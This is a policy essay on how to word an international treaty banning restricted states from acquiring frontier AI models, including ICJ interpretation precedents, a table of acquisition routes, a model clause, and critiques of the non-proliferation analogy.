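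A recent case shows how much a court may narrow general words. The International Court of Justice ruled on Ukraine's complaint that Russia had broken a treaty against financing terrorism (*The Court delivers its Judgment in the case*, 2024). The treaty defines "funds" as "assets of every kind", then lists only financial examples, such as bank credits, shares and bonds. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the court excluded weapons and training camps from the definition, so the alleged supply of weapons to armed groups in Ukraine fell outside the treaty.

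International Law Blog's *Narrow Interpretation of the Term Funds* (2024) notes that only three judges openly argued for the broad meaning. One of them, Dalveer Bhandari, quoted "assets of every kind" and remarked, "One could stop here." Verfassungsblog (2024) objected that the ruling makes it illegal to send terrorists money but not to give them the bullets they would buy with it. The criticism seems fair as policy, but the text gave the court some support, because a treaty about *financing* that lists only financial documents does not obviously cover guns.

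General words can also come to cover things the drafters never imagined. In 2009 the same court had to interpret an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica use a river for "commerce". According to Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009), the parties had chosen a generic term for a permanent arrangement, so its modern meaning applied and Costa Rica could carry tourists on the river. By the same reasoning, "acquire" in a long-lasting AI treaty could cover a technique nobody had invented when the parties signed.

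A pure list is the riskier choice for AI, because methods change much faster than treaties. A drafter in 2022 would probably have listed theft and sale, but might not have thought of collecting a model's written reasoning through thousands of false accounts. A state could also argue that the parties meant to permit any route they didn't list. A pure catch-all avoids both problems, but every accusation may then begin with a dispute about what the clause means.

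The usual compromise is a general ban followed by examples, introduced by "including". The definition of "funds" had this form, and even added "but not limited to", but the court still read it narrowly. The examples should therefore be as different as possible. If they include theft, training on rented chips and fine-tuning a published model, all they have in common is that the state ends up with the model, so a court would struggle to find a narrower category to limit the ban to.

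### Which routes the text must name

General wording plausibly covers theft and purchase, but the treaty may need to name foreign-hosted training, distillation and fine-tuning. A state could describe any of those three as lawful use of a service or as its own independent work, which it could hardly do with a stolen file. The table applies the verbs "receive", "make" and "otherwise acquire" to each route.

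| Route | Do the three verbs cover it? | What must the text add? | Who bears the duty? | What would reveal a breach? | What would escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes, "otherwise acquire" | Attempts | The state, and the supplier that guards the weights | Data leaving the supplier, informers | A stolen copy running on a few chips |
| Purchase | "Receive" covers a sale of weights; sealed copies and company takeovers are in dispute | The powers to copy and alter | Buyer and supplier | Licences, merger filings, payments | A secret gift between allies |
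| Foreign-hosted training | "Make", if the state itself trains the model | "Anywhere", and the state's companies | The state and the host | The host's customer, billing and power records | A run divided among many hosts under false names |
| Distillation | "Make", once the student is a frontier model | Attempts, and checks by suppliers | The state and the supplier | Coordinated accounts, training records | Training on bought transcripts that stops just below the frontier |
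| Fine-tuning | Doubtful, since "make" may mean from scratch | The route itself | The state and the publisher | Large training runs, informers | Small runs on a few chips |

A ban on acquiring frontier AI covers theft if the state succeeds in taking a usable copy, because a ministry with a stolen model has clearly acquired it. The text still needs to ban attempts, so that it also covers failed break-ins.

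The treaty wording covers purchases less reliably than the hypothesis assumes. "Receive" plainly covers a sale of the weights, but whether the ban covers sealed copies and company takeovers depends on the disputed meaning of "control". The wording should name the powers to copy and alter the weights instead of relying on "control", even if it never mentions buying.

The conclusion about foreign-hosted training and distillation is roughly right, but the reason given for it is wrong. Independent work would help a company defend itself in a copyright case, but a state that has also promised not to *make* a frontier model would be admitting a breach if it claimed to have done the work itself. If the ministry's model is above the line, the ministry has either made it or acquired it, and the accuser does not need to decide which.

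These routes need extra wording for other reasons. A general ban on making forbidden models binds only the state itself, and only once such a model exists. The drafter therefore has to say where the ban applies, add a duty of prevention that covers companies and hosts, and ban attempts.

Fine-tuning is the strongest candidate for explicit mention in the text. A state that downloads a lawful model and improves it can argue that the developer made the model and the state only adapted it, as millions of users do. That is a reasonable reading of the ordinary meaning of "make". MIRI's draft avoids this argument by including fine-tuning in its definition of a training run, and an acquisition ban should do something similar.

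### A model clause

The following clause combines a general ban with a mixed list of examples and separate duties for suppliers.

1. A restricted state shall not make, receive or otherwise acquire a frontier model anywhere, or acquire the power to copy or alter one. It shall not attempt to do so or seek help in doing so.
2. This ban includes stealing a model, training one on chips in another country, training one on another model's outputs, and further training a released model until it becomes a frontier model.
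3. A restricted state shall stop people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing any of this, at home or abroad. If it finds that it or they have a frontier model, it shall report the model within seven days and delete every copy.
4. A supplier state and its companies shall not give anyone except another supplier a frontier model or the power to copy or alter one, or promise to do so. Publishing the weights counts as giving them to everyone.
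5. A supplier state shall make its companies guard their weights to the agreed standard and report intrusions. It shall also make them identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power or collect outputs on a large scale, and share warnings with other suppliers.
6. No party shall knowingly help a restricted state to break this ban, including by funding or hosting the work.
7. A frontier model is any model above the line of ability set in the annex, whoever made it and by whatever method. If a restricted state trains a model above the annex's computation threshold without declaring it, the other parties may presume that it was attempting to make a frontier model, unless it shows otherwise.

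The list in paragraph 2 mixes theft with several kinds of training so that a court cannot easily limit "otherwise acquire" to one of them. The list omits purchase because "receive" and the powers to copy and alter already cover it. The clause uses those powers instead of the term "control". A customer who sends requests through an API has neither power, so ordinary use remains legal.

The numbers are in an annex because the parties will have to change them often. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. An acquisition ban could copy this arrangement, but restricted states would want a vote, since a lower threshold would make some of their existing models illegal.

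The clause needs limits on both ability and computation because each has a weakness. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on computation does not stop progress, since better data and algorithms keep improving the models trained below it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly, but say that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a careful company could exceed the ability limit by accident. The clause requires the company to stop and give up the model, and a sensible treaty body would not punish it further if it reported promptly.

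### A licensed copy in a sealed data centre

Suppose a supplier installs a frontier model in a sealed building in a restricted state, and the state's ministries pay for a licence to use it. The supplier's staff hold the keys and run the machines. The NPT's wording would leave the legality of this arrangement in dispute, and a stationing ban like the one in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would forbid it. The model clause would allow it, because the ministries can use the model but cannot copy or alter it.

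The arrangement stops being legal if the supplier hands over the decryption keys or signs a contract promising to do so in a war. If the state storms the building and gets only an encrypted file, it has still attempted to acquire the model, which is also a breach.

Customised models are harder to classify. Some suppliers fine-tune a private version of a model on examples the customer sends, but keep that version on their own machines. If the supplier can inspect and refuse each request, it still has the power to alter the model. If the contract obliges it to carry out whatever training the ministry orders, the ministry has that power in practice and the arrangement breaks the ban. Inspectors would have to read the contract to tell which case applies.

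A drafter who distrusts seals and contracts could add a stationing ban, which would prohibit keeping the model in the country. Inspectors would find this easier to enforce, since they would only need to show that the model was there. But the state's hospitals and ministries would have to send their data abroad to use the model, which many governments would refuse to allow.

### A student trained on bought transcripts

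A ministry could buy ten million conversations with a frontier model from a data vendor and train its own model on them, without opening an account with the frontier model's supplier or agreeing to that supplier's terms. The users who wrote the questions might not know that their conversations had been sold.

If the student model is above the line, the ministry is in breach, wherever the conversations came from. The supplier is not in breach merely because somebody resold its customers' conversations. The vendor's home state is in breach only if it knowingly helped, though a supplier state would be wise to require its data vendors to check their buyers.

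If the student is below the line, the case depends on whether the ministry was attempting to make a frontier model. The presumption would not help the accuser. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, training a model that uses 30 billion weights for each token takes

6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is about a third of MIRI's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. If the annex used the same threshold, the ministry would not have to declare the run. The accuser would need a document or a witness showing that the ministry was aiming for the frontier, and without one the clause would not reach this case.

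### An open model improved past the line

Suppose the annex sets the line at the ability that the best closed model had six months ago. A restricted state downloads an open model that is eight months behind, which is lawful. It then trains the model further and gains the equivalent of four months. If the training is very quick, the result is

8 − 4 = 4 months behind

and the state has a frontier model. It has broken the ban, because paragraph 2 names this route. The publisher has kept its promise, since it gave away a model that was below the line.

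The breach would not last long. Two months later the frontier would have moved on, the same file would be six months behind, and the state could lawfully keep it. If the training itself took three months, the model would be

8 + 3 − 4 = 7 months behind

when it was finished, and would never have been illegal. Only a fast and skilful programme crosses the line, and inspectors may have just a few weeks to notice it.

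The treaty should make clear that a past breach still counts even if later progress elsewhere makes the model legal. Otherwise a state would have a strong reason to delay an inspection until then. If a company exceeded the limit by accident and reported it, deleting the model seems wasteful when it will be lawful in two months. The parties could let the company leave the only copy with inspectors until that date.

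### Whether non-proliferation suits a general-purpose technology

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the non-proliferation approach is unsuitable for AI because AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. AI has far more civilian uses. It has no essential ingredient, like enriched uranium, that a few suppliers can withhold. Its strategic value rises gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

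The *Chemical Weapons Convention* partly answers the point about civilian uses, because it shows that an acquisition ban can coexist with a large civilian industry. The treaty lets a state own toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, though it was also used as a weapon in the First World War.

But that test would not work for a frontier model, because the same file serves every purpose. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, whereas AI has no separate harmful mode that a treaty could forbid. The model clause therefore has to ban the whole AI model, including all its peaceful uses, and leave the state with older models and hosted access. Critics are right to stress that this requires states to give up much more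 than the chemical treaty does.

The point about ingredients is weaker. Klyman and Piliero also reject the nuclear model, but they accept that advanced AI needs a finite physical input, chips. Restricting chips does little to prevent fine-tuning, which needs few of them, but it seriously hinders training from scratch. Suppliers can also withhold closed weights if they guard them well. AI Frontiers argues that companies want to make their models widely available to profit from them, but most of the leading American developers make their money by selling access while keeping the weights.

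A more serious problem is that AI's value rises gradually, so any line is arbitrary. A model five months behind the frontier is only slightly more useful than one seven months behind. Still, treaties have drawn arbitrary lines before. Scher and colleagues mention the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a test of 151 would hardly have been more dangerous. They argue that a number avoids disputes about the meaning of words. An AI line would be harder to maintain because it would have to keep moving. AI Frontiers also concedes that superintelligence might have the sudden effect that nuclear weapons had, in which case a ban that kept a state even a few months behind could matter a great deal.

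Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, since the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They also expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, software, cloud access and skilled staff.

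They are right that counting does not work for weights, and a secret gift or a small fine-tuning run might well escape any inspection. Good drafting would not make China comply if it had no intention of doing so. But export controls, their alternative, have much the same gaps. Their examples of weak enforcement include Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services, and they believe DeepSeek trained on Western models' outputs. These are foreign-hosted training and distillation, two of the routes a treaty would have to name. A government that preferred export controls to a treaty would still have to write rules for both routes.

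Klyman and Piliero would rather limit how states use AI than which AI they have. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union restrained their navies' behaviour without limiting their ships. Such rules would be easier to agree on, and states could adopt them alongside an acquisition ban. Klyman and Piliero also recommend the Outer Space Treaty's principle that states are responsible for their companies' activities. Paragraph 3 of the model clause applies a similar principle to AI because private companies do most of the training.
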